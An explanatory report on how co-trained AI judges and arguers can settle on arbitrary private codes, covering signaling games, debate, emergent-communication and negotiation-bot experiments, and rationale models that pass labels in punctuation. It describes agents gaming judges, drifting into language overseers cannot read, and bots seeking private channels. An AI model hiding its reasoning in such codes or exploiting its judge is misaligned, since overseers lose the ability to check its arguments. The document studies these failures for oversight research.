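# Arbitrary conventions and language drift between co-trained judges and debaters

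## Conventions between an arguer and a judge

AI developers shape a model's behaviour largely through reward. The model produces an answer or an action, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This works only if the scorer can tell good outputs from bad ones. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by whether people can demonstrate or judge them. People can show a robot how to pick up a block. They can't demonstrate a backflip in an unfamiliar robot body, but they can recognise a good one. In the hardest tasks, they can neither demonstrate a good answer nor judge one by inspecting it, because its flaws are too subtle for them to find or it rests on more material than they can read.

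Irving and colleagues propose letting models help with the judging, in a game they call debate. Two models see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one model's win is the other's loss. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one model might answer Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge doesn't have to weigh every consideration about Alaska and Bali, because the exchange follows a single line of argument to a point she can settle. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings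 and fail in others.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict what a human judge would decide, and using that model to judge most of the debates.

Debate is one of several setups that involve arguers and a judge. An *arguer* is a model that is rewarded for convincing a judge. Both debaters are arguers, and so is a lone model that writes a proof for someone else to check. The *judge* is the model or person whose verdict sets the arguer's reward. A model judge is itself rewarded when its verdict matches a label, such as the right answer or a human's verdict. In *co-training*, developers update the judge and the arguers in the same process, either at once or in turns, so each side's training environment consists largely of the other side. If the judge has come to favour arguments with numbered steps, arguers earn more reward by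 numbering their steps. If they happen to do this more often when they are right, the judge earns more reward by looking for numbered steps.

Irving and colleagues did not train the judge and debaters together in their experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the picture and the judge did not. Each debater named a digit at the start, one honestly and one falsely, and they took turns revealing six pixels in all. The researchers had trained the judge, an image classifier, beforehand and then kept it fixed. It identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, and the honest debater won 88.9% of the debates. Joint training, they wrote, "would be particularly bad as a test of debate", because it requires knowing the correct labels, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. Another worry about joint training is what the judge and debaters would be saying to each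 other by the end of it.

### Two lanterns, two codes

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), set out to explain how language can rest on convention when nobody met to agree on it. He started from coordination problems, in which people need their choices to fit together and there is more than one good way to do so. Examples include choosing which side of the road to drive on and signalling. The standard example of signalling is the lantern signal of Paul Revere's ride, which Lepore and Stone simplify in *David Lewis on Convention*.

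The sexton of Boston's Old North Church knows whether the British are coming by land or by sea. Revere does not know, but he decides where to mount the defence. The sexton can hang one lantern or two. The lanterns have no effect on the British, so all that counts is whether the defence meets the attack: if it does, both men get 1, and otherwise both get 0. A plan for the sexton assigns a number of lanterns to each route. A plan for Revere assigns a defence to each number of lanterns. Each man has four plans, and if the two routes are equally likely, these are their average payoffs (the same for both men):

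| Sexton's plan | Revere: one means land, two means sea | Revere: one means sea, two means land | Revere: always defend land | Revere: always defend sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One if by land, two if by sea | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Two if by land, one if by sea | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always one | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always two | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

In the two cells with a payoff of 1, the men have a perfect code. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither man can do better by changing his plan alone, and it is strict because he would do worse. If Revere goes by "one means land" and the sexton switches to the opposite code, the payoff drops from 1 to 0, and if the sexton stops varying the lanterns, it drops to ½. The table also has equilibria with lower payoffs, in which Revere ignores the lanterns. Nothing in the payoffs favours one perfect code over the other.

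In a Lewis signaling game between an arguer and a judge, the state is whether an answer is right or wrong, the signal is some feature of the argument for it, and the act is the judge's decision to accept or reject it. If the arguer opens arguments for right answers with "Note that" and arguments for wrong ones with "Clearly", a judge that has learned this convention can decide correctly from the opening words alone. The reverse convention works equally well if the judge has learned it. The game fits debate training less closely, because Lewis's players share a payoff, as an arguer and a judge do when training rewards both for a correct verdict, while two debaters have opposed payoffs.

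### More signals, more codes

Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, describes the general case, with *n* states, *n* signals, *n* acts and one correct act for each state. Shuffling the signals in any perfect code, and the receiver's responses to match, gives another perfect code with the same payoff. The first state can go with any of *n* signals, the second with any of the remaining *n* − 1, and so on, so there are *n*! such codes. That makes 2 codes for two signals, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten.

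Suppose that each of the *n* signals also has an ordinary meaning, that an outsider reads the messages by it, and that the pair has chosen one of the *n*! codes at random. A given signal has its ordinary meaning in (*n* − 1)! of these codes, because the other signals can be matched to the other states in any order. The outsider therefore reads that signal correctly with probability (*n* − 1)!/*n*! = 1/*n*. Since this holds for each of the *n* signals, the outsider reads one of them correctly on average.

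With three signals, there are six possible codes. One is the ordinary code, under which the outsider reads all three signals correctly. Three codes swap a pair of signals and leave one correct, and the other two move every signal and leave none correct. That makes six correct readings over six codes, an average of one per code. With equally likely states, a person who guessed without looking at the messages would also be right one time in *n*, so under a random code, knowing the ordinary language perfectly gives no advantage over guessing.

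Assuming a random draw is too pessimistic for language models, because a model that has learned from human text starts training with "land" meaning land. Lewis relied on something similar for people, which he called salience. One option stands out, people try it, and success sets a precedent. The economist Thomas Schelling had asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York if they couldn't arrange it beforehand, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) also cites philosophers who treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, depending on how likely a solution is to emerge and to last. On that view, English between two language models is still a convention, but one they are much more likely to settle on than another code. The payoffs would not keep them using English, though, if another code came to earn as much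 reward.

### Why a code persists

A *convention*, in the sense needed for trained models, is a pairing of signals with responses that benefits each side as long as the other keeps to it. It is *arbitrary* if another pairing would have served equally well. Lewis's definition also requires that everyone expects everyone else to conform, and that they all know this. Neural networks can develop a stable code without such knowledge, as honeybees do with their dances, and the incentive to keep to it is the same.

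A chance imbalance between two codes can grow into a fixed convention. Suppose an arguer happens to use the first code in 51 episodes out of 100 and the opposite code in the other 49. A judge that reads by the first code is right 51 times, compared with 49 for a judge that reads by the opposite code, so training nudges the judge towards the first. The arguer then also does slightly better with the first code and uses it more, which further increases the judge's advantage from reading by that code.

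Skyrms describes the same process with the replicator dynamics, equations in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. These equations also describe a limiting case of reinforcement learning, which makes them relevant to reward-trained models. With two equally likely states, almost every starting mix of strategies leads to a perfect code, and which code emerges depends on the mix. With three states, some populations get stuck using one signal for two states, and the receiver is then right in two cases out of three. So a pair that trains together may end up with a code that an outsider cannot read and that also loses information.

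Mild pressure from outside may not shift an established code. Lewis noted that the highway patrol punishes people who drive on the left in America, but that he would still drive on the left if everyone else did. Skyrms gives a numerical example with two states, in which state 1 has probability 1/3 and a correct act earns 1. Each signal carries no penalty in its "own" state and a penalty of 0.3 in the other. A sender who uses the signals the wrong way round loses 0.3 every time and nets 0.7. If he alone switches to the signals without a penalty, the receiver misreads all of them and he nets 0. His best alternative is to always send signal 1, which nets about 0.47. The wasteful code is a strict equilibrium. By analogy, a penalty on unusual language matters a good deal before a code has formed and much less afterwards, unless the penalty is large or both sides change together.

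### Cheap talk and literal meaning

Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they are free to send and do not directly affect payoffs. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the founding model, in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver takes an action that affects both. When their interests diverge somewhat, the sender in equilibrium divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. The model determines how much information the sender conveys, but not which words the sender uses for each interval.

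Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a job applicant, Sally, who wants a demanding job if and only if her ability is high, which is also what the employer wants. In one equilibrium, she says "my ability is high" when it is. In others, she says "swordfish" when her ability is high and "sauerkraut" when it is low, or "my ability is low" when it is high, and the employer understands her. All of these are equilibria because a message in these models has no meaning apart from who sends it when. Farrell and Rabin call the differences between such languages "inessential" because Sally ends up in the right job in every one. There is also always an equilibrium in which the employer ignores her altogether, as Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes for cheap talk in general.

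That verdict is fair if Sally and the employer are the only people concerned. But a human who oversees a model judge also reads the transcript. It matters to him whether the argument is in English or in an arbitrary signal like "swordfish", yet no one's payoff depends on whether he understands it.

In *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993), Joseph Farrell restored a role for ordinary meaning by assuming that the players already share a language. The literal meaning of an unexpected message is then clear, and the receiver only has to decide whether to believe it. On this view, an equilibrium is implausible if a sender could break it with a new message that is credible once the receiver takes it literally. Farrell called equilibria that survive this test neologism-proof, and some games have none. According to Farrell and Rabin, people start from the usual meaning of a message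 and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

There is some evidence that people behave this way. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, found that subjects played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof, and that senders departed from an equilibrium when they had a credible new message to send. But literal meaning needs more than a shared vocabulary. In *Fragile meaning* (2024), another experiment, subjects could not be sure which messages with obvious meanings were available to the sender. They came closer to ignoring the messages than to using them, even though their interests agreed completely.

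In the game of two routes, fixing the meaning of the words rules out the inverted code but does not ensure that the players communicate. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, analyse the same game with "low" and "high" in place of land and sea, and forbid both players any plan that runs against the order of the words. Plans that ignore the state or the message are still allowed. Gordon and colleagues then discard every plan that another plan matches in all cases and beats in some, which leaves only the ordinary code. Without the restriction on meaning, this second step eliminates nothing. In training terms, reward pushes the pair towards some informative code, but making that code English takes an *anchor*, something outside the training loop that holds language in place.

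### Two questions about a verdict

An overseer can ask whether a verdict is correct and whether a human can check the argument that led to it. The second question concerns *legibility*, which is how well a reader outside the training loop can follow and check a text. A system can pass either test and fail the other.

Irving and colleagues describe a debate that meets both criteria. Two models debate how many primes there are below some enormous number. One gives the total and the count for the lower half. If it is lying about the total, it is also lying about one of the halves, and its opponent says which. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number. The judge needs only addition, subtraction and one primality test. If both sides play well, the verdict is right for reasons that anyone who knows arithmetic can follow.

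Next, suppose the sexton and Revere secretly adopt the swapped code, and a farmer on the road has heard "one if by land". The British come by sea, so the sexton hangs one lantern. Revere sends his men to the shore, while the farmer barricades the road. Revere's decisions are all correct, but the farmer misreads every signal and would be better off with one he knew he could not read.

In the digit experiment, the judge sometimes reached false verdicts even though every pixel the liar revealed was genuine. The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, and the judge was easily persuaded that a 4 was a 9 or that a 5 was an 8. In the first case, a person holding the picture could confirm each revealed pixel and still see at once that the digit was a 4. Irving and colleagues suspect that these lies succeeded because the rules did not let an honest debater point to a black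 pixel where an 8 would have a white one.

A debate over a proof thousands of pages long could fail on both counts if the judge had come to side with whichever model cites more lemmas by number, and both models had learned to cite irrelevant ones. The wrong side would win, and a reader who doesn't know the mathematics could not tell.

These cases call for different tests. Comparing verdicts with known answers would not reveal the swap in Revere's code, because every verdict would still be correct. Readers who rated arguments for clarity would not notice anything wrong with the pixels.

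### Where the judge's labels come from

In Lewis's game, the payoff depends on the truth, because the men win only if the defence meets the attack. Revere's decisions will therefore be right however odd the codes are. Whether the same is true of co-training depends on the labels developers use to train the judge.

The digit judge was trained on *ground truth*, meaning correct answers known independently of the judge. A signal that misleads such a judge lowers its reward, so training works against the signal, though these labels don't favour readable arguments over unreadable ones. The drawback, which Irving and colleagues raised, is that ground truth exists for questions that somebody has already answered, and debate is meant for the others. A feature that correlated with right answers during training may stop doing so on new questions, where the arguer is rewarded for the judge's acceptance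 and no label corrects the judge.

Human verdicts are available for more questions, and a code that a human judge does not know cannot sway her. But she makes errors of her own. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, and a judge model trained on biased verdicts learns the bias. A model that stands in for her also adds further errors, which arguers can exploit in every debate she does not see. Comparing their verdicts on the same debates would show how far the model's have drifted from hers.

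A third possibility is to train the judge on its own verdicts, for instance by using its most frequent answer over several attempts as the label. This rewards the judge for consistency whether or not its verdicts are correct, so it can earn full reward by accepting every confident argument or by rejecting them all.

The last source is agreement among several models. Two judges rewarded only for agreeing on ten yes-or-no questions can agree on all ten in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, only one of which is correct on every question. Agreement is good evidence only when the judges err independently. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, and the judges are unanimous even when they are wrong. Co-training tends to push judges towards making the same mistakes,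 because a mistake they all make doesn't reduce their reward.

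## Agents that invented codes or drifted from English, 2016–2018

David Lewis and Skyrms analysed games with a handful of states and signals. Around 2016, AI researchers began to run similar games between neural networks, with photographs as the states. The networks started with no language, and training rewarded them only for success at the task. A chatbot that imitates human conversations learns which words tend to follow which. Researchers hoped that networks that had to communicate would also learn to use words to achieve goals.

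*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) used two networks, a sender and a receiver. Both see the same two photographs, say of a cat and an apple, but only the sender sees which one is the target. The sender picks one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, and the receiver uses it to choose a photograph. Both earn 1 if the receiver chooses the target and 0 if not. After training, the pairs succeeded in 99% to 100% of test games.

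Lazaridou and colleagues also checked whether the symbols had meanings such as "cat". The photographs showed 463 kinds of object in 20 categories, such as mammals and weapons. They grouped the objects by the symbol the sender used most often for each, then counted how many belonged to their group's majority category. At best, 46% did, compared with 19% when symbols were assigned at random. In a second version of the game, the sender might see a Chihuahua where the receiver saw a Boston terrier, so the networks could not rely on the details of one picture. The networks still coordinated, and Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that the symbols seemed to capture general concepts and not low-level visual properties.

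Making the symbols readable required human labels. In one experiment, the sender alternated between playing the game and learning to name objects with 100 English words. People who were then shown the sender's word and the two pictures chose the target 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016), which reports earlier pilot experiments, had already warned that agents could succeed at the game with a code that didn't match the meanings of natural language.

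### Agents that combined symbols

The agents in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) developed a more language-like code. They move around a simulated flat surface with coloured landmarks. Each agent has a goal that the others cannot observe, which may be for another agent to go to a certain landmark. Each also has its own randomly rotated view, so "top left" would mean nothing to the others. At every time step, an agent can emit one of 20 abstract symbols, which all the agents receive. The agents share a reward and run copies of the same network.

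Without the symbols, the agents could do no better than head for the middle of the landmarks, and their average test reward was −0.920. With the symbols, it rose to −0.392. Separate symbols came to stand for actions, for landmark colours and, when there were three agents, for individual agents. Mordatch and Abbeel translate a typical message as GOTO, BLUE, but the agents used only arbitrary symbols. The action usually came first, because the listener could then set off before it received the destination. When there was only one landmark, the agents formed no symbol for it.

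Incentives besides task success helped produce this code. The agents earned reward for predicting one another's goals, which favours clear messages, and received a penalty for using rare symbols. The penalty depended on the logarithm of a symbol's share of everything the agents had emitted so far. Before any weighting, the penalty per use is about 1.2 points for a symbol with a 30% share and about 5.8 for one with a 0.3% share, so synonyms disappear. Mordatch and Abbeel say the agents learned to combine symbols partly because of this penalty and partly because they trained in many different environments at once.

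### One game under three sets of limits

In the same month, *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) reported that two bots had developed grounded language "with no human supervision". Four of the five researchers then examined what such results depend on. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) used a world of 64 objects that vary in colour, shape and style, with four options for each. An answering agent sees an object, and a questioning agent that can't see it must name two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. The questioner sends a symbol and the answerer replies with one. After a second such exchange, the questioner guesses. Both agents receive the same reward for a correct guess.

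Kottur and colleagues trained the pair on 80% of the objects, under three sets of limits, and tested it on the rest:

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a code for the whole object. Symbol 14 followed by 31 meant a red filled triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. A new object had no code, so the pair usually failed on it.

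The agents had three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, enough to give each of the three attributes and twelve values its own symbol, but they developed a different code. The questioner used its first symbol to convey which two attributes it needed. The answerer's two replies, meaningless individually, together identified one of the 16 possible combinations of values.

Kottur and colleagues got readable symbols only when they cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The answerer could then no longer tell the second round from the first, so its replies had to follow the same rule in both. The questioner sent Y to ask for shape, X for colour and Z for style. The answerer's symbol 1 always meant blue in reply to X and triangle in reply to Y.

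An outsider could learn this code from 15 entries, three for the questions and twelve for the answers, whereas the serial numbers need at least one entry per object. The code was still arbitrary, one of 3! × (4!)³ = 82,944 equivalent assignments. All three codes earned full reward on the training objects, so the reward did not favor the readable one. Debaters built from language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens and can reread the whole transcript, so in those respects they resemble the first pair much more than the third, although they start from English.

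### Success on random numbers

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both versions of Baroni's earlier photograph game. For every pair of test photographs, they computed how similar the two were in the input, in the sender's internal representation and in the receiver's, then correlated these lists of similarities. In the 96 of 100 runs that succeeded with shared photographs, the sender's and receiver's lists correlated at 0.98, but each correlated with the input list at only 0.33. The agents had come to agree with each other by moving away from the similarities in the input. In the four failed runs, the networks stayed closer to the input.

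Some of the shifts were odd. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender's representation. For a telephone and a cabin in a field, it rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random numbers. Agents trained on shared photographs still identified the target 95% of the time, and agents trained on different photographs 87% of the time, where chance is 50%. Random numbers don't depict objects, so agents can succeed at this game without symbols for cats or apples. When the researchers swapped which of the two inputs was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs, which suggests that the symbols expressed a comparison. For example, one symbol could mean "the target has the larger value in position 12", and a receiver that makes the same comparison will choose correctly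 whatever the numbers describe. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) likens such codes to hashes, short strings computed from the raw content of a picture.

A comparison would also explain an odd result in the original experiments. One type of sender succeeded 99% of the time with only two symbols, which Lazaridou and colleagues interpreted as a rough division between living and non-living things. But a receiver choosing between a cat and a cow could not use a symbol that only meant "living", so the symbol must have depended on both pictures.

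### Negotiators that left English

The agents so far had no English to lose. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, started with networks that had learned it from people. (The lead author is Mike Lewis of Facebook's AI lab, not the philosopher.) They collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. A network trained to imitate these dialogues wrote fluently but gave in too easily, so the researchers added reinforcement learning:

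1. They train a network on the human dialogues to predict each next word and the final division, and set up two copies, A and B.
2. A and B receive the same items and different private values. They exchange messages until one of them ends the dialogue.
3. Each outputs the division it takes them to have agreed on. If the two outputs match, each scores the value of its own items. Otherwise both score 0.
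4. The training program compares A's score with the average so far. A higher score makes every word that A produced more likely in that context, and a lower score makes it less likely. Later words count for more.
5. After every four such updates, A gets one update on human dialogues, as in step 1. B never changes.

If A scores 8 when the average is 6, its last word gets a weight of 2. Each step back from the end of the dialogue multiplies the weight by 0.95, so a word twenty places earlier gets about 0.72. When a dialogue scores above average, all of A's words get some credit, including any stray repetitions.

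When the researchers updated both agents, the language diverged from English. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, attributed this to using the same parameters to decide what to say and how to say it, so an update that improves the bargaining can damage the wording. Drift also depends on whether the partner is learning. If agent B is fixed, it has learned only from human text, and agent A gains nothing by repeating a word in a way that B can't interpret. If B is also learning, it can come to respond usefully to the repetition, which gives both agents a reason to keep it. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) also describes ungrammatical and repetitive text as a common result of training directly on the goal. Both teams avoided the problem by letting reward change the agent's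 choice of move but not its wording. Researchers developed other remedies for drift from 2019 on.

Freezing B and interleaving human dialogues kept A's language close to English. A's perplexity on human messages, roughly the number of equally likely next words at each step, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that the rise may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. A averaged 7.1 points against the imitation model's 4.2, whereas two copies of the imitation model had roughly tied.

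A did worse against people, scoring 4.3 to their 5.0, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell to 67.3%, from 76.5% for the imitation model. Part of what A had learned worked only on B. The reward-trained models tended to rephrase the same demand repeatedly, which was more effective against the imitation model than against people, who often walked away. The version that also simulated future dialogues before choosing a message would open with "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had picked up a pattern in the human data, where messages that begin with agreement usually end the negotiation. The sentences were good English, but "Deal" no longer meant that the model accepted the offer. Training against a fixed partner prevents the two sides from building a code together, but the model being trained can still learn to exploit the partner's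 habits.

### The shutdown that didn't happen

Facebook described both the drift and the decision to keep the partner fixed in its June 2017 announcement. That summer the press presented the drift as a cause for alarm. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language" (Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*). Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that "there was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down". The team had stopped some experiments because it wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and continued with training that rewarded proper English.

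It is less clear how much the strange messages conveyed. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), a reprint of an Atlantic article, gives a sample in which one bot says "i can i i everything else" and the other replies "balls have zero to me to me", with the last two words repeated many times. A spokesperson for the lab said that such exchanges sometimes ended in a deal. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told reporters that bots might repeat a word five times to ask for five items. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), was struck by how much the text resembled Google Translate's output for nonsense input.

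Agents can agree on a division while ignoring most of each other's messages, so an occasional deal doesn't show that the repetitions carry meaning. A better test would be to change the number of repetitions and see whether the partner's division changes too, but Lewis and colleagues published no such test.

The story returned in early 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, posted about wanting private channels. Kahn points out that these agents' parameters no longer changed. Reward therefore could not have been pushing them towards a code, and they were probably imitating science fiction and human forum posts.

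### Task success and meaning

In 2016, Lazaridou and colleagues could treat near-perfect scores and symbol groups somewhat purer than chance as tentative evidence that their agents had words for things. That inference no longer held after the results with random numbers.

Researchers began to measure communication separately from reward. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) distinguishes *positive signaling*, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or intends to do, from *positive listening*, where a message changes what the other agent does. Positive signaling can occur without positive listening, because an agent's partner may ignore its informative messages. In games where communication is only one of several ways to succeed, the first question, according to *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), is whether the agents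 use their language meaningfully at all.

Passing both measures does not show what the symbols mean. The agents that played with random numbers pass both, because the sender's symbol depends on the target and the receiver could not score 95% without using it. An arguer and a judge that relied on opening words such as "Note that" would also pass.

Other researchers have since used random inputs to check new agents. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023), agents trained to communicate about photographs scored no better than chance on noise, which suggests that their messages depended on more than low-level features.

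## Explanations that passed the answer in punctuation, 2016–2019

A neural network can classify a text accurately without showing which parts of the text led to its answer. In fields such as medicine, people need to check those reasons. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) addresses this problem with two networks. A *generator* reads the whole text and selects a few words, and a *predictor* predicts the label from those words alone. The selected words are the explanation, or *rationale*, and researchers call the method selective rationalization. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes this setup as the first two-player game of its kind for text.

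Lei and colleagues tested their method on beer reviews whose writers had also rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate. Training reduces a single loss for both networks, the squared error of the predicted rating plus a penalty that grows with the number of selected words and the number of separate pieces. The training data doesn't mark the right words, so the method relies on the stated assumption that "a short selection is interpretable". For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences that human annotators had assigned to that topic, compared with 80.6% for a rival method.

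The generator acts as an arguer and the predictor as its judge, but the generator is not rewarded when the predictor is wrong, because the reward depends on the true label. The setup is also a Lewis signaling game, in which the label is the state, the selection is the signal and the prediction is the act.

### A comma for one label, a full stop for the other

The reward does not require the selected words to justify the label. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple code that exploits this. The generator classifies the review itself, then selects one comma if the review is negative and one full stop if it is positive. The choice of marks is arbitrary, but the predictor learns which mark goes with which label. If the generator always classifies correctly, the predictor's accuracy is perfect, even though the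 only explanation a person gets for a negative label is a comma.

The length penalty favours this code. In the settings Lei and colleagues used, starting or ending a piece adds twice as much to the penalty as selecting a word. A lone comma in the middle of a review adds 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 units. The phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", from one of their reviews, adds 6 + 2 × 2 = 10.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, named this failure *degeneration*. In their example, the generator selects the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. The predictor can see the selected word's position, so it can infer the label whatever the word is. They argue that such codes are less likely when the label is a graded rating, as in the original experiments, because a graded rating gives the generator finer feedback than a yes-or-no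 label.

In all these codes, the predictor uses only the selected words, as the method requires, but the generator has already chosen the label for reasons nobody can see. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) argues more generally that a generator can contain a complete classifier and control what the predictor learns, in which case a short rationale makes the system no easier to interpret.

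### Colour words in beer reviews

To look for degeneration in practice, Yu and colleagues trained the original method on passages about a beer's appearance, each labelled positive or negative. They penalised selections of more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. The generator tended to choose colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". The predictor was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a network that read the full text.

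Most of these passages begin with the beer's colour, so colour words are nearly always available. Yu and colleagues suggest that the generator used some colours for positive reviews and others for negative ones. They call the pattern "a clue of degeneration", and the evidence supports little more than that. They published no list of which colours went with which label. Drinkers may also prefer some colours to others, in which case "yellow" is weak but real evidence of the label. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a code that fitted the training reviews and failed on new ones, but a generator that chose uninformative words would also lose accuracy. The original test of rationale quality could not have detected a colour code, because colour words do come from sentences about appearance.

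Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence. They built a generator that first predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction as an input when it selects words. This makes a code easy to form. They also trained a separate network, the *complement predictor*, on the words the generator had left out. In a version of the appearance task with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the full text gave 87.1% accuracy, and each generator selected about eight words:

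| How the words were selected | Predictor, from the selected words | Complement predictor, from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Original generator | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Original generator, trained against the complement predictor | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Generator with a predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Generator with a predicted label, trained against the complement predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% |

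When the generator had a predicted label and no opponent, the words it selected gave the predictor almost the same accuracy as the full text. Yet removing those words hurt the complement predictor less than removing random words did. The selected words were very useful to the predictor trained with the generator but of little use to anyone else, as one would expect of a private code. For one negative review, this kind of generator selected ". looks", "no" and "no".

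The original generator looks much better on this test, and its degeneration was only partial. Removing the words it selected worsened the complement predictor's performance more than removing random words did, so most of its selections probably carried real information.

### Checking the words left over

The complement predictor also provides a remedy, in which the generator is penalized unless the complement predictor's error exceeds the predictor's by a set margin. Under the comma code, the complement predictor receives the whole review except for one comma, so it does about as well as the predictor and the generator incurs the full penalty. To avoid it, the generator has to select the informative words. In the table, this lowered the complement predictor's accuracy from 85.8% to 73.6% and the predictor's by 1.7 points.

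Yu and colleagues also gave people the leftover words. People guessed the label correctly 58.0% of the time when the new method had made the selection and 63.5% when the original method had, against about 50% by chance. The new method works less well when there are too many informative words to fit in a short selection. On a task of matching similar technical questions, the leftover words remained almost as useful as the selected ones.

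Even a perfect score on the leftovers does not rule out a code. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, give a counterexample with four film reviews. It works with sentences like these:

| Review | Label | Selected | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good | Positive | good | The film was |
| The film was not good | Negative | The, good | film was not |
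| The film was bad | Negative | bad | The film was |
| The film was not bad | Positive | The, bad | film was not |

The predictor can classify all four correctly if it treats "The" as meaning "not". The complement predictor can only guess, because each leftover text occurs once with each label. The example shows that a code can include informative words like "good" and still mislead a reader, though Wäldchen and colleagues don't claim that this is likely with real data.

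### Opposed generators

Chang and colleagues prevent a generator from signaling the label with a comma by adding a second generator that can imitate the signal. For the positive label, one generator reads positive reviews and the other reads negative reviews. Both try to select words that pass as evidence of a positive review. A discriminator acts as the judge and learns to tell which kind of review the words came from. A similar set of two generators and a discriminator is trained for the negative label.

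If the first generator selects full stops, its opponent can do the same, since negative reviews also contain them, and the discriminator can only guess. Words that are more common in positive reviews are harder to imitate. Suppose "excellent" occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, and both generators select it whenever they can. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, "excellent" then comes from a positive review 86% of the time (30 cases out of 35). The first generator therefore does best by selecting words that distinguish the labels.

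The formal result behind this argument assumes that a review is an unordered collection of words that occur independently, so it doesn't cover codes built from combinations such as "The" and "good". In tests on beer and hotel reviews, the selections matched human annotations better than the original method's did on five of six topics. The exception was beer aroma, where the combined score for precision and recall was 40.1, compared with 57.3 for the original method. Chang and colleagues think this may be because the annotations for aroma often mix praise with criticism, while their generators select one or the other.

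### How noise becomes a code

These remedies penalise a code but don't explain how it starts. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) traces it to early training, when the generator still selects words nearly at random. By chance, it may select a hyphen in some negative reviews. The predictor learns that a hyphen means "negative", and the generator then gets more reward for selecting hyphens in negative reviews. The predictor usually learns faster than the generator, so it fits these random selections before the generator has found better ones. Selections improved when the predictor learned more slowly, and were best when its learning rate was about a fifth of the generator's.

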